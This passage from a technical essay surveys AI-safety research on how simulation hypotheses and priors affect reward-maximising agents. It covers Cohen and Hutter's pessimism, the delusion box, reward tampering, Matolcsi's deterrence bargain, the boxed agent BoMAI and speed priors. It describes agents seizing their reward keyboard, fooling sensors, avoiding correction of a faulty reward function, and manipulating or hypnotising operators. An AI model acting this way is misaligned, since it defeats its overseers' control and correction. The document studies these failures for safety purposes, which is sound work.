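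Cohen and Hutter use this sensitivity to make the agent avoid unprecedented events. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling the operator's keyboard, some world-model matches the true environment until that event and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Like any hypothesis that diverges from the true environment only after a certain action, this model loses no weight relative to the true environment before the event. If c is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set. The agent then avoids the event, without being told that it is bad, because the worst case afterwards is zero reward.

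The proof gives a bound. Let w(μ) be the prior weight of the true environment μ, and let k be the prior weight of the zero-reward version divided by w(μ). The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-c}{k\,w(\mu)}$$

Programs in the model class must be able to detect the event within their time and memory limits. If w(μ) is one half and k is one thousandth, a 99% guarantee requires c to be 99.9995%. The agent must then include every model with at least five millionths of the weight, even a simulation that punishes ordinary work. A c this high keeps the agent from harmful novelties but also exposes it to threats from very improbable simulators.

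If one simulation punishes plain summaries and another punishes everything else, every plan has a worst case of zero, and the agent lets a mentor, who may be a person, choose its action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Both results assume that the agent's prior gives some weight to the mentor's policy and to the true environment, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.

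In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter describe a simulated-reward hypothesis in which the reward comes from a keyboard inside a high-fidelity model of Oxford. If this model is right, the agent's best plan may be to take over the keyboard. In a rival model, the reward is how satisfied the modelled operators are. An agent that averages over the models would gain from trying a takeover to see which is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would refrain, because the rival model predicts little reward from a takeover. Cohen and Hutter call this reassurance informal and don't claim to have settled the matter. The argument requires the rival model to have enough weight to enter the set.

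### Tampering with a reward within reach

An agent has the same reason to take over the modelled keyboard in Oxford as a physical one. An agent can also want to seize the source of its reward while giving no weight to the hypothesis that the reward comes from inside a simulation, and researchers have studied that case in more detail.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box* between an agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. At first the box changes nothing, but part of each action is a program for the box to run, so the agent can replace its observations with whatever it likes. An agent that maximises reward will program the box to output the maximum reward, 1.

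To find out when it will do so, they compare two bounds. If the agent gives probability q to the box existing, using it is worth at least q. Leaving it alone is worth at most qr + (1 − q), where r is the reward the agent expects without the box if there is one. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

$$q>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

For r = 0.8, the bound is 83%. This equals the threshold from the greeting example with L = 1 and G = 0.2, because the bound assumes that the agent could lose everything if an attempt fails. If the agent would lose only 0.1 by trying to use a box that isn't there, it will try once the weight reaches one third.

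Ring and Orseau also consider agents with other aims. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to produce a predictable sequence, and an agent with a goal defined by its observations uses the box to display the goal. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn anything new about the world from it. When the environment can also alter the agents' code, the reward maximiser behaves, in a simplified case, just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can have full reward at every step as long as it survives.

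*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes the program that turns information into reward, or the feedback that trains this program. In *input tampering*, which the paper identifies with the delusion-box problem, the agent leaves the program alone and feeds it misleading information. In the room, rewriting the automatic scorer's code is reward-function tampering, and sticking a photograph on the scorer's camera is input tampering.

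The two problems need different remedies. Against the first, an agent can judge its plans by its present reward function, even for times when that function may have been replaced. It then gains nothing from a rewritten function that gives the maximum reward. However, it may protect a faulty reward function from correction, because a corrected one would lead it to act differently later. In a small grid world by Everitt and colleagues, an agent is meant to collect diamonds but starts with a function that rewards rocks. If it takes into account how a new function would change its later actions, it avoids the user who could correct it and gathers rocks. A version that plans as if its present function will always guide its actions doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds.

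To guard against input tampering, designers can make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has stuck a photograph on its camera knows that it did so, so the photograph doesn't make it believe that the room is in a better state. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent that gives half its weight to the simulation hypothesis believes that the document has been summarised in either a physical room or a simulated one, and the designers have to decide whether the simulated summary counts.

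### What differs when the source is simulated

An agent in the base world that tampers with a camera gets what it wanted, because fooling the camera raises its reward. An agent in the base world that greets imaginary simulators gets a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.8. It is wrong about the facts, and the lower reward corrects the mistake if the agent has another chance.

On the simulated-reward hypothesis, the agent also can't directly affect the last step in delivering its reward, because that step happens on a machine in the outer world. If the simulation is faithful, the agent has the same motive to seize the keyboard as it would in the base world. But if simulators are watching and choosing what to reward, the agent has to guess what would please them, and better security on the physical keyboard doesn't change that.

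This limits what an analysis of the physical reward process can establish. Everitt and colleagues draw causal diagrams and look for paths from the agent's actions through the reward process to the reward. If no path runs through the scorer, the agent cannot actually gain by interfering with it. But the diagrams contain the designers' assumptions about the environment, and an agent with weight on σ also plans around paths that exist only in σ, such as one where greeting the simulators leads to a higher reward. The agent may give up reward to follow such a path, even though a correct diagram of the base world does not contain it.

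### Using the hypothesis as a deterrent

The same weight can discourage the agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose it could seize the keyboard and enter 1 at every step. In the base world, this gives a reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.8 for honest work. In one simulation, which has weight p, honest work also gives 0.8, but the simulators stop all reward after a seizure. The expected reward from seizing the keyboard is then 1 − p per step, so an agent that averages over the hypotheses leaves the keyboard alone once p exceeds 20%. The agent that plans for the worst case over 95% of the weight leaves it alone once p reaches 5%.

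Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea of restraining an AI this way to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The idea later appears in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". In Matolcsi's version, people in the future have built a superintelligence that shares their aims and have spread across much of the universe. They use a small part of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI.

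When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must prevent other dangerous AIs, otherwise leave people unharmed, and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated. If it complies, it receives ten planets in the outer universe. If it harms people or starts testing the simulation hypothesis first, it receives at most a server to run on. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and it gives up one planet if it spares people.

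If the AI values planets equally, it should comply when 10p > 1 − p, which means when p exceeds one eleventh. The ban on testing matters because an AI that could find out whether it was in a simulation without giving anything up would comply in simulations and do as it liked in the base world.

The AI may lose more than one planet, since keeping Earth habitable may also delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks people would readily give up one part in 10 million, which is ten times that maximum loss and gives the same threshold of one eleventh.

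Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued against several versions of the idea. He said that people can't fool an AI with simulations run on present technology, can't get half the universe by offering less than half a universe, and can't offer the AI resources that it would have to hand over to them in the first place. Matolcsi accepts these objections, but in his version humanity's distant descendants run the simulations, ask for one planet, and offer resources from worlds where people kept control.

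Soares's more damaging objection is that there may be too few such worlds. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without believing that a fifth of possible futures go well. The outcome may already be nearly certain, and the 20% may only reflect not knowing which outcome it is. Soares estimates that if success would take 75 lucky quantum coin flips, the survivors could hardly buy a single star for the losers with everything they own.

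The arithmetic supports him on what matters. Let s be the share of worlds in which people succeed, and suppose each successful world runs N simulations and pays ten planets in each. An AI that counts observers weighs the sN simulated cases against the 1 − s real ones, and complies if

$$10N\times s>1-s$$

The left side depends only on the total number of planets offered, 10N, so ten times as many simulations with a tenth of the planets in each would have the same effect on an AI that values planets equally. If s is one in a million, each successful world has to give about a million planets in total, which is very little for a civilisation that owns many galaxies. If s is the chance of winning 75 coin flips in a row, it has to give about 4 × 10²². Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He also thinks the relevant share includes every civilisation roughly like ours, counted from perhaps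 200 years ago, and not only the futures that branch off from today. That is a reasonable reply if an AI would treat those civilisations as evidence about its own simulators, but neither he nor his opponent has a way to estimate s.

Soares also expected that the survivors would have trouble finding out what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors wouldn't know which had taken over elsewhere. This problem arises when the worlds making the bargain never observe each other, but simulators can watch the AI they are running and give it whatever it values. The simulators might prefer to use the planets for something else, but Matolcsi needs only a few people to care enough, and says he would be one of them.

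He lists further ways the plan could fail. The AI may dismiss the argument, or want something so terrible that nobody could decently give it ten planets. It may kill many people while taking over, because being the first AI to take over is worth far more than the deductions from its prize. It may also find so many other possible simulators that it can't tell what they want. The keyboard example shows this last problem if we add a second simulation, with the same weight as the first, in which seizing the keyboard earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns nothing. Honest work is then worth 0.8(1 − p) and seizing the keyboard is worth 1 − p, so the deterrent has no effect at any weight.

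An agent like AIXI differs from the collector of planets in two ways. First, its reward never exceeds 1 per step, so the simulators can't make up for a tiny p by offering an enormous reward. The cap also helps them, because the agent has little to gain from the rest of the universe once its reward is secure. Matolcsi expects an AI that cares only about its survival or its reward signal to accept harsher terms, such as handing power to a successor that serves people, in return for a guarantee that it will survive. Second, under the universal prior, running more simulations raises p only with certain output rules, so the simulators may be unable to strengthen the deterrent by adding copies.

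### Acting as if unsimulated

The agent could simply ignore σ and choose whatever is best in the base world. By its own estimate, it loses no expected reward by doing this as long as p is below the threshold. At p = 0.6, it loses 0.08 of expected reward per step in the first greeting example, or 0.56 if the simulation gives no reward for a plain summary. An agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to accept either loss.

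In his story about the Oracle, Matolcsi's reason for acting this way was that more depends on choices in the base world. If a good choice secures a billion planets there and ten in a simulation, the agent should do what is best in the base world unless the odds favour the simulation by more than 100 million to one. In the essay on deterrence he doubts this reasoning, because the simulators' universe might be vastly larger than ours, and even a tiny slice of it could be worth more than everything within our reach. If pleasing the simulators secured a trillion planets, the agent should do so once it gave the simulation more than about 0.1% of the weight.

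He still concludes that people should probably change nothing, because they have no idea what their simulators want beyond ordinary decency, though he is a little suspicious of such a convenient answer. For an agent with bounded reward, this ignorance is a better reason than the stakes to act as if unsimulated. If every simulation that rewards greetings is matched by an equally weighted one that punishes them just as much, the two cancel, and the averaging agent acts as if unsimulated without a special rule. The argument fails when some simulators' wishes are easier to guess than others'. Matolcsi thinks this applies to an AI about to take over Earth, since the descendants of its makers would have an obvious interest in that moment.

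If the operator's room is physical, the policy gets him the plain summary he asked for, whatever the agent believes about simulators. But seizing the keyboard still earns the agent a reward of 1 in the base world, and the policy removes the one consideration that might have deterred it, the possibility that simulators punish takeovers. The operator would prefer an agent that ignored the simulators who want greetings and heeded the ones who punish takeovers. To build one, he would first have to identify these hypotheses in a model class where none of them is labeled.

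## A prior that penalises memory use

A designer can reduce the weight of a whole group of hypotheses without labelling them, by penalising something that they all need and the others don't. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) penalises memory use. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs in a sealed room and plans only for the reward it can get before the door opens. BoMAI's prior gives less weight to world-models that use a lot of memory while the door is shut. The penalty was meant to help produce an agent with no reason to seek power outside the room, but it also affects some hypotheses in which the reward comes from inside a simulation.

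### The sealed room

BoMAI works in episodes, each with a fixed number of timesteps. The operator enters the room, the door locks, and he starts the episode. If he presses the button to leave early, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining timestep gets a reward of 0. At the start of each episode, the agent picks its most probable world-model and uses it to find the plan with the highest expected reward in that episode alone.

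The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act on anything it tells him until he leaves. By then he has entered all the rewards for the episode. So nothing the agent causes outside can raise any reward it is planning for.

All this requires a room that lets nothing out. Cohen and colleagues (2021) propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) around the outside. They think a nation or a large company could afford it. In the version Cohen described in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the operator types by blocking laser beams with his hands, and a leak into either vacuum sets off explosives.

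In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. This is more likely the more the agent expects to learn from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove, under the same assumptions about the prior, that BoMAI eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it calling on the mentor falls to zero. The same is true of the pessimistic agent. Cohen used a mentor because an agent that explored by itself would be insatiably curious. He wrote that it would have to try killing everyone to make sure that this wasn't a cheat code.

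He also had the agent plan with only the most probable model, because he guessed that in a Bayes mixture, simulators with a combined weight of one fiftieth might be enough to take over the world. An agent that uses only the top model ignores the simulators unless one of their world-models is the most probable.

### The reward given and the reward stored

The sealed room makes power over the outside world useless to the agent, but the agent also has to believe this. Its reward is stored as a number in a computer's memory, and somebody could change that number later.

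Suppose the operator enters 0.6 and leaves. If the reward is the number he entered, it stays at 0.6, but if it is the number stored in the computer's memory, the agent could earn 1 by tricking him into having the memory cell overwritten. Until somebody tampers with the memory, these two world-models predict the same rewards, so only the prior can favour one over the other.

An agent that plans with the stored-reward model still has a use for the outside world, even when the room works as its designers intended. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with "nice" properties doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave nicely. They needed a prior that would favour the given-reward model without anyone writing down either model.

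### One tape for the room and one for the world

In BoMAI's model class, every world-model is a Turing machine with five tapes. The machine alternates between a phase for the episode and a phase for the time between episodes, and some tapes work in only one phase.

| Tape | What it holds | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tape | The agent's actions | The machine reads the next action | Reading an action starts a new episode |
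| Noise tape | Random bits | Available | Available |
| Output tape | Observations and rewards | The machine can write | Locked |
| Bounded work tape | ℓ cells of working memory | Available | Available |
| Unbounded work tape | Unlimited working memory | The machine can't move along it | Available |

A program for the true environment can fit the room onto the bounded tape. While the door is shut, it computes only the operator, the screen and the keyboard. After the episode, it uses the unbounded tape to compute everything else, such as the news, the weather and what the operator does with the agent's advice. It then writes the room's new state to the bounded tape for the next episode. Delaying the computation of the outside world causes no errors, because nothing passes through the walls during an episode.

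The stored-reward program has to write the reward before the output tape locks, but the reward depends on what happens after the operator leaves. By then, the program must therefore have computed where he goes, whom he talks to and whether anyone alters the memory cell. It can do this only on the bounded tape, which also has to hold its simulation of the room.

The prior then penalises the length of that tape:

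$$w(\nu)\propto\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

If β is one half, each extra cell halves the prior weight. A stored-reward model that needs 40 more cells than the given-reward model starts with 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) times less weight.

The weight also has to depend on the machine itself, which the first paper leaves open. A Turing machine follows a table of rules and is always in one of a fixed number of states, so it can store some information in the state it occupies. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues therefore count a doubling of the number of states, S, as one more cell:

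$$w(\nu)\propto\frac{\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}}{S^2N_S}$$

N_S is the number of different machines with S states. It grows exponentially with S, so a machine with a long table of rules gets little weight, much as a long program does under the universal prior. Running time does not reduce a machine's weight, and neither does memory used between episodes.

### Benign models and the theorem

The theorem classifies world-models by the real-world features that their rewards model. Here, rewards "model" a feature if they match it under every sequence of actions. A feature can be any function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world, as long as it has a value at least once between any two of the agent's actions.

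A world-model is *benign* if it models some feature whose value in an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. The given-reward model is benign. The stored-reward model isn't, and neither is a model whose rewards match no feature of the real world.

A lemma covers memory. Let Space(ν) be the memory that a model uses during an episode, μ the true environment, and ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ the most probable model at the start of episode i. For every policy π,

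$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le\mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right]=1$$

With a severe enough penalty, the most probable model will almost certainly stop using more memory than the truth needs. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models larger than μ into a single rival. The probability that the rival's likelihood exceeds c times μ's infinitely often is at most 1/c. If β is small enough that μ's prior weight is more than c times the rival's, the rival must exceed that likelihood ratio to become more probable than μ. The probability that it does so infinitely often is therefore below 1/c.

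The required β can be extremely small. In the first paper's version, suppose the machine that computes μ gets the same share u of the weight among machines at every tape length. The larger models then have a combined weight of β/((1 − β)u) times μ's. If u is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the designers want the probability of failure to be below one in a thousand, the proof requires a β of about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰. Each extra cell then reduces a model's prior weight as much as 1,010 extra bits of description length would.

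The theorem also needs the *Space Requirements Assumption*, which is that any non-benign model uses more memory than μ if it is sufficiently accurate about what happens under the agent's actual policy. A model is sufficiently accurate if the probability it assigns to every event in the agent's future, however distant, is within some small ε of the true probability.

The convergence theorems imply that the most probable model is within ε of the truth from some episode onwards, and the lemma implies that it almost certainly stops using more memory than μ. If it were still not benign after that, it would have to use more memory than μ under the assumption, which is a contradiction. The most probable model is therefore benign in every episode from some point on, with a probability that approaches one as β approaches zero.

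The theorem gives no guarantee for β = ½ and sets no limit on how long the agent takes to become harmless. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this will happen much sooner than the theorem guarantees. The agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, and the mentor can demonstrate this in early episodes. It should take much longer to form a detailed picture of an outside world it never sees.

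A tiny β also delays useful learning. Suppose an accurate model of the room needs a million more cells than a crude one. With β at 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, the accurate model starts about a billion bits behind. If it gains 1,000 bits per episode from better predictions, it needs about a million episodes to catch up.

### Whether larger environments take more memory

The Space Requirements Assumption is plausible because modelling the room and the outside world together should take more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of the looser claim that larger environments need models with more memory.

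They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, as it stood in September 2019. For each environment, they considered agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, and kept the one with the least memory, measured by the width of its widest hidden layer. They measured an environment's size by how many numbers describe its state, and left out environments where the agent sees raw pixels. Ten environments remained.

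| Numbers that describe the state | Smallest successful width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

Width tends to increase with the size of the environment, but difficulty also matters. The two environments with 24 numbers are an ordinary and a harder version of the same walking task, and the harder one took a network four times as wide.

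This is weak support for the assumption. Most people who enter a leaderboard want a high score and have no reason to look for the smallest network that works. Choosing good actions to balance a pole is also a different task from predicting everything the pole might do. The assumption concerns a room and the same room plus its surroundings, whereas the leaderboard covers unrelated tasks. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs in which one environment contains the other, but they found no existing data of that kind. They present the exercise mainly to show that the assumption can be tested.

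### What the penalty does to simulated operators

Cohen and colleagues don't apply their definitions to simulated-reward hypotheses, so the answers in this part are inferences from those definitions.

If a simulation always matches the base world, whatever the agent does, it models the number on the physical keyboard. That number doesn't depend on anything the agent causes outside during the episode, so the simulation is benign.

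A simulation that rewards greetings to the simulators is also benign. Its rewards exactly match a feature that equals 1 when the screen shows a greeting and otherwise equals the number the operator enters. Everything that determines this feature's value is in the room. A benign world-model can therefore be false, and can make the agent do its job badly, as long as it gives the agent no reason to interfere with the outside world.

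The simulators could set the last reward of the episode according to what the computed operator does after he leaves, such as whether he runs the agent's program on a powerful machine. The matching real-world feature is an outside event that the agent's text caused, so this simulation isn't benign. Like the stored-reward program, it has to compute the consequences on the bounded tape, so the prior penalises it for the memory it uses.

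The outer world adds very little to the penalty. A program can compute its stars, its civilisation and its simulators' deliberations between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised, and needs only enough states to run the calculation. During the episode, the program has to track the same room as the base-world program, and also store a note of anything the simulators have decided to reward. If the note takes three cells and β is one half, the simulation's prior weight falls by a factor of eight. If the simulators never depart from the base world, the program needs no note, and the memory penalty is the same for both programs.

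Simulators could also use the free time between episodes to get around the definition. They could work out which text would lead the operator to do what they want, then leave an instruction on the bounded tape to reward that text. The model would count as benign because the reward would depend only on what appears on the screen, even though the simulators chose the text for its effects outside. A 1,000-character text would take 8,000 cells at eight bits per character. A single cell might be enough to favour "yes" over "no" as the answer to an important question.

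When the prior still penalised running time, a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a similar model. The model predicts the true reward for any action the mentor might take. For other actions it can predict any reward, except that its prediction for the action it rates highest must be true. It can therefore steer the agent to any action that earns at least as much as the mentor's best, without ever making a false prediction about an action the agent takes. Cohen replied that if the model chooses actions for their effects outside, the assumption he was then using rules it out, and otherwise it is benign. With the newer prior, this reply works only if the model chooses during the episode.

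A simulation could be smaller than the true environment if it ignored unlikely actions. The true environment needs enough memory to handle the strangest text the agent could print, such as a puzzle that leads the operator to cover a whiteboard with calculations. A simulation could use a shorter tape by answering all such texts with a blank and a reward of 0. If this saves 100 cells and the simulators' instructions take 10, the simulation is 90 cells smaller than the true environment. But an honest program that takes the same shortcut doesn't need the instructions, so it is 10 cells smaller still and gets 1,024 times the simulation's weight when β is one half. The penalty therefore tends to favour honest programs, unless the simulators find a way to save memory that a simple honest program cannot use.

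### Objections that the new prior answers

When Cohen asked for criticism on the forum, the prior penalised both the Turing machine's description length and its number of computing steps per episode. In May 2019 he replaced description length with the number of states. According to a note from February 2020, the prior is "totally different, and much better", and two of the assumptions people had criticised are obsolete. The design also no longer needs a chamber that would give the operator amnesia.

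Paul Christiano won $90 for showing that the original prior behaved strangely. The penalty applied to the Turing machine's running time but not to the computation needed to write out the machine's description. A program could therefore calculate its predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every sequence of actions, and build them into the machine as a table. Christiano estimated that the speed penalty would have no effect until N exceeded any number that a program of about a trillion bits could produce. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that scheming civilisations would dominate this prior at perhaps one in five, which he considered very high.

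Under the memory penalty, a machine can still prepare a table between episodes, but the table is useful only if it fits on the bounded tape. With two possible actions at each of 100 steps, a full table covers about 10³⁰ action sequences, so storing it takes far more memory than simulating the room.

In the discussion of Wei Dai's alien predictor, Cohen also relied heavily on speed, arguing that a program in which aliens run a prediction algorithm must be slower than the algorithm alone. Dai replied that the program might still be shorter, because specifying an alien that invents the algorithm could take fewer bits than specifying the algorithm itself. If the true quantum model needs exponential time, β has to be close to 1 for that model ever to rank first, and a moderate difference in speed then hardly matters.

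The newer prior doesn't penalise computation time. A classical machine can simulate a quantum system with fairly little memory if it is allowed exponential time, so slowness no longer counts against the true model. This removes Dai's reason for expecting fast alien predictors to gain more weight than the true model. Alien predictors are still possible under this prior, however, and the aliens can now think for as long as they like between episodes.

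Cohen used to assume that a bad model wastes time on computing the outside world. David Krueger won $20 for objecting that a bad model could waste hardly any time if it reused the operator's thoughts about what he will do after he leaves as its forecast of the outside world. Cohen answered that the model couldn't reuse them perfectly, since the operator doesn't imagine everything that will matter in later episodes.

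The same trick could save memory. The bounded tape already holds the operator's mind, so a program could read his intentions from there and predict a reward of 1 whenever he intends to tamper with the computer. This model technically meets the definition of benign, because an intention is an event in the room. But an agent that planned with it would still try to make the operator want to tamper. The agent would learn that the model was wrong when the operator entered an ordinary reward, but by then he might already be on his way to tamper with the computer.

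### Objections that remain

Christiano also doubted that the theorem needed the special prior, because a false belief about reward loses weight each time the agent acts on it and so can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted dangerous beliefs to be outweighed without the agent having to test them by doing something dangerous. Christiano thought this aim was stronger than what the theorem establishes. He is right about the 2021 version too, which also doesn't cover the episodes before the limit.

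Dai asked how anyone would choose β. If it is too small, the agent makes only crude predictions, and if it is too large, the agent may be unsafe. Cohen proposed starting from the safe side and gradually allowing more complex models. Dai pointed out that this works only if some range of β is both safe and useful, and if the designers can tell when they are about to leave that range. They were discussing speed, but a memory penalty has the same problem.

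Other objections concern what the agent does to the operator inside the room, which no prior over the outside world can prevent. Dai gave a probability above 0.9 that, if episodes and answers were long enough, the agent could best get reward by using something like hypnosis, or by giving the operator a world view that persuades them to be generous. The operator might then spread these ideas outside, even though the agent never aimed at that. Cohen thought a disaster was unlikely if nothing pushed towards it, and suggested that a second person watch the operator and be able to end the episode. Dai worried that repeatedly blocking one kind of manipulation and trying again would give a catastrophic kind more chances to appear.

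Another commenter expected the agent to solve no problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen agreed, but expected manipulation to be fairly hard. Even a cooperative operator gets the answers that earn the most reward, which may not be true. In Dai's example, the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent says yes, the operator leaves and the remaining rewards are 0, so the agent says no.

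Cohen and colleagues suggest that the operators return in a later episode and ask for the best argument against the agent's earlier proposal, so that they become better judges over time. Dai had objected that this argument might be just as misleading as the proposal, and that checking it requires a further argument, and so on, in a tree that grows exponentially. The paper also considers blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The agent would need the operator to carry out the threat, and he could do nothing after leaving.

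The theorem also requires the box to work. One commenter doubted that people could build a room to hold an agent that might understand physics better than they do. Cohen answered that a person and a computer with a limited supply of energy very probably can't send signals by any unknown means. If they could, the outside world might affect the reward before the episode ended. Freezing the outside world would then cause errors, and the true environment might fail the test for a benign model.

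The forum user cousin_it asked how the agent would avoid running simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen admitted that the design has no protection against this. The memory penalty doesn't help, because a program can simulate any number of people between episodes without lowering its prior weight.

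## Other ways to reduce the weight

The memory penalty barely increases when a hypothesis includes an outer world, because a program can compute that world's stars and simulators between episodes. A penalty on computing time does include that work. Two other approaches don't penalise resources. One rewrites the hypotheses so that none needs an output rule, and the other has the agent ask a person what to do when its leading hypotheses disagree.

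### Charging for computing time

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to data that take a long time to compute. It is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program whose length ℓ is at most i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs get more steps and every program gets twice as many in each new phase. Data that appear in earlier phases get more weight.

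Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out what this means for a single program p that needs t(p, x) steps to output the data so far, x. They also proposed a variant that counts length only once:

$$w_{\text{original}}(p)\approx\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad w_{\text{variant}}(p)=\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The first formula holds up to a constant factor. In the variant, doubling the computing time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Both priors are for predicting a sequence, but the same weights can apply to programs that also read an agent's actions.

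In the earlier example with invented numbers, simulation C was 10 bits shorter than the base world because its outer world had simpler laws. The table shows C's odds against the base world if C also takes longer to run.

| C's computing time relative to the base world | Universal prior | Variant | Original speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
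| 2²⁰ (about a million) times | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) times | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1 to 1,024 |

Schmidhuber's version is kinder to C because it counts C's 10-bit saving twice.

Under a speed prior, the odds between two hypotheses can change even while they predict equally well, because t, the total time needed to produce the whole history, grows with every step. Suppose a program for the base world needs time proportional to n to produce a history of n steps, while a program for the simulation needs time proportional to n⁴ because it must compute all of the simulators' civilisation as it spreads through three-dimensional space. The simulation hypothesis then loses weight relative to the base-world hypothesis by a factor of n³, or about 30 bits after 1,000 steps and 60 bits after a million, even if it never makes a wrong prediction. Filan and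 colleagues prove a general result for their variant of the prior. If some program outputs the data within a certain time, the share of programs whose time grows faster than that goes to zero.

A simulation that is slower only by a constant factor loses a fixed number of bits. If it always takes 1,000 times as long, it loses 10 bits. The penalty for start-up time shrinks as the history grows. Suppose the outer world needs 10³⁰ computation steps to produce its simulators, and after that each step of the room takes 10¹⁰ computation steps, the same as in a rival program with no start-up. The simulation is 66 bits behind after the room's first step, but only one bit behind after its first 10²⁰ steps.

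The penalty also applies to the base world, whose program computes every star, but it is too small to favour a program that computes only the room. If computing the universe takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as many steps as computing the room, the penalty reduces the universe program's advantage by 332 bits. A room-only program has to describe the operator's memories directly, instead of letting them develop from simple starting conditions, and that surely takes more than 332 bits. Programs that compute whole universes therefore remain the main competitors, and the speed prior only changes the odds between them.

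It also weakens the guarantees for prediction. In a deterministic environment that a program can compute in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the history's length), the number of wrong predictions can grow without limit, but at most logarithmically, whereas under the universal prior it has a fixed limit. For random environments, Filan and colleagues prove a bound for their variant but leave the question open for Schmidhuber's original. If quantum physics takes exponential time on a classical computer, the true model may fall outside both guarantees. If its computing time doubled with every step, it would lose half its weight (one bit) per step.

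Both priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but not in polynomial time. Filan, Hutter and Leike prove the second claim by contradiction. If a fast program could compute the predictions, another fast program could output the opposite of each one. The predictor would then be wrong at every step of an easily computed sequence, but it should make only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

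### Reasoning about a zoo without computing it

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a speed prior would keep simulators out. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which people want to know what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Before the year begins, they give a predictor the data from a sensor and use it to predict the next bits.

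Taylor first considers a predictor that takes into account that somebody is running it. This should remove the saving in description length that simulators get because the universal prior doesn't account for a reasoner being part of its world. But aliens could build many predictors of the same kind, feed them the same data, and follow it with whatever bits would give them control of the humans' system. As with Yudkowsky's copied agent, the humans' predictor should then assign a high probability to being one of the aliens' predictors, and so predict the bits the aliens chose.

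The aliens could also do this without computers, by populating real planets, which Taylor calls zoo Earths, and using tiny robots to influence what the person in the room writes. A rule to ignore simulated people would not exclude these planets.

The designers could give more weight to predictors whose answers affect more of the universe, since an original Earth probably has more influence than any single zoo. They would need a measure of importance before the predictor had learned anything about the world. If the measure overvalued some region of space, the aliens could give their zoos access to that region. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right, as was Paul Christiano when they discussed it.

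A speed penalty looks more promising, because a zoo Earth needs an entire alien civilisation around it, which would take a long time to compute. Taylor objects that a short, fast program could take the zoo into account without computing it. The program might contain the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning, something like a *logical inductor* (an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved). It would estimate how likely Earth is to be in a zoo and what the zookeepers would want, much as a person can think about a distant civilisation without simulating its inhabitants.

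A commenter asked how the program could know what the aliens would make the person write without simulating the aliens. The objection has some force, because predicting that "aliens will interfere" doesn't determine any of the text. The program can predict the person's ordinary behaviour in detail and use abstract reasoning only when the person departs from it, but it still has to guess the aliens' message well enough for the message to work.

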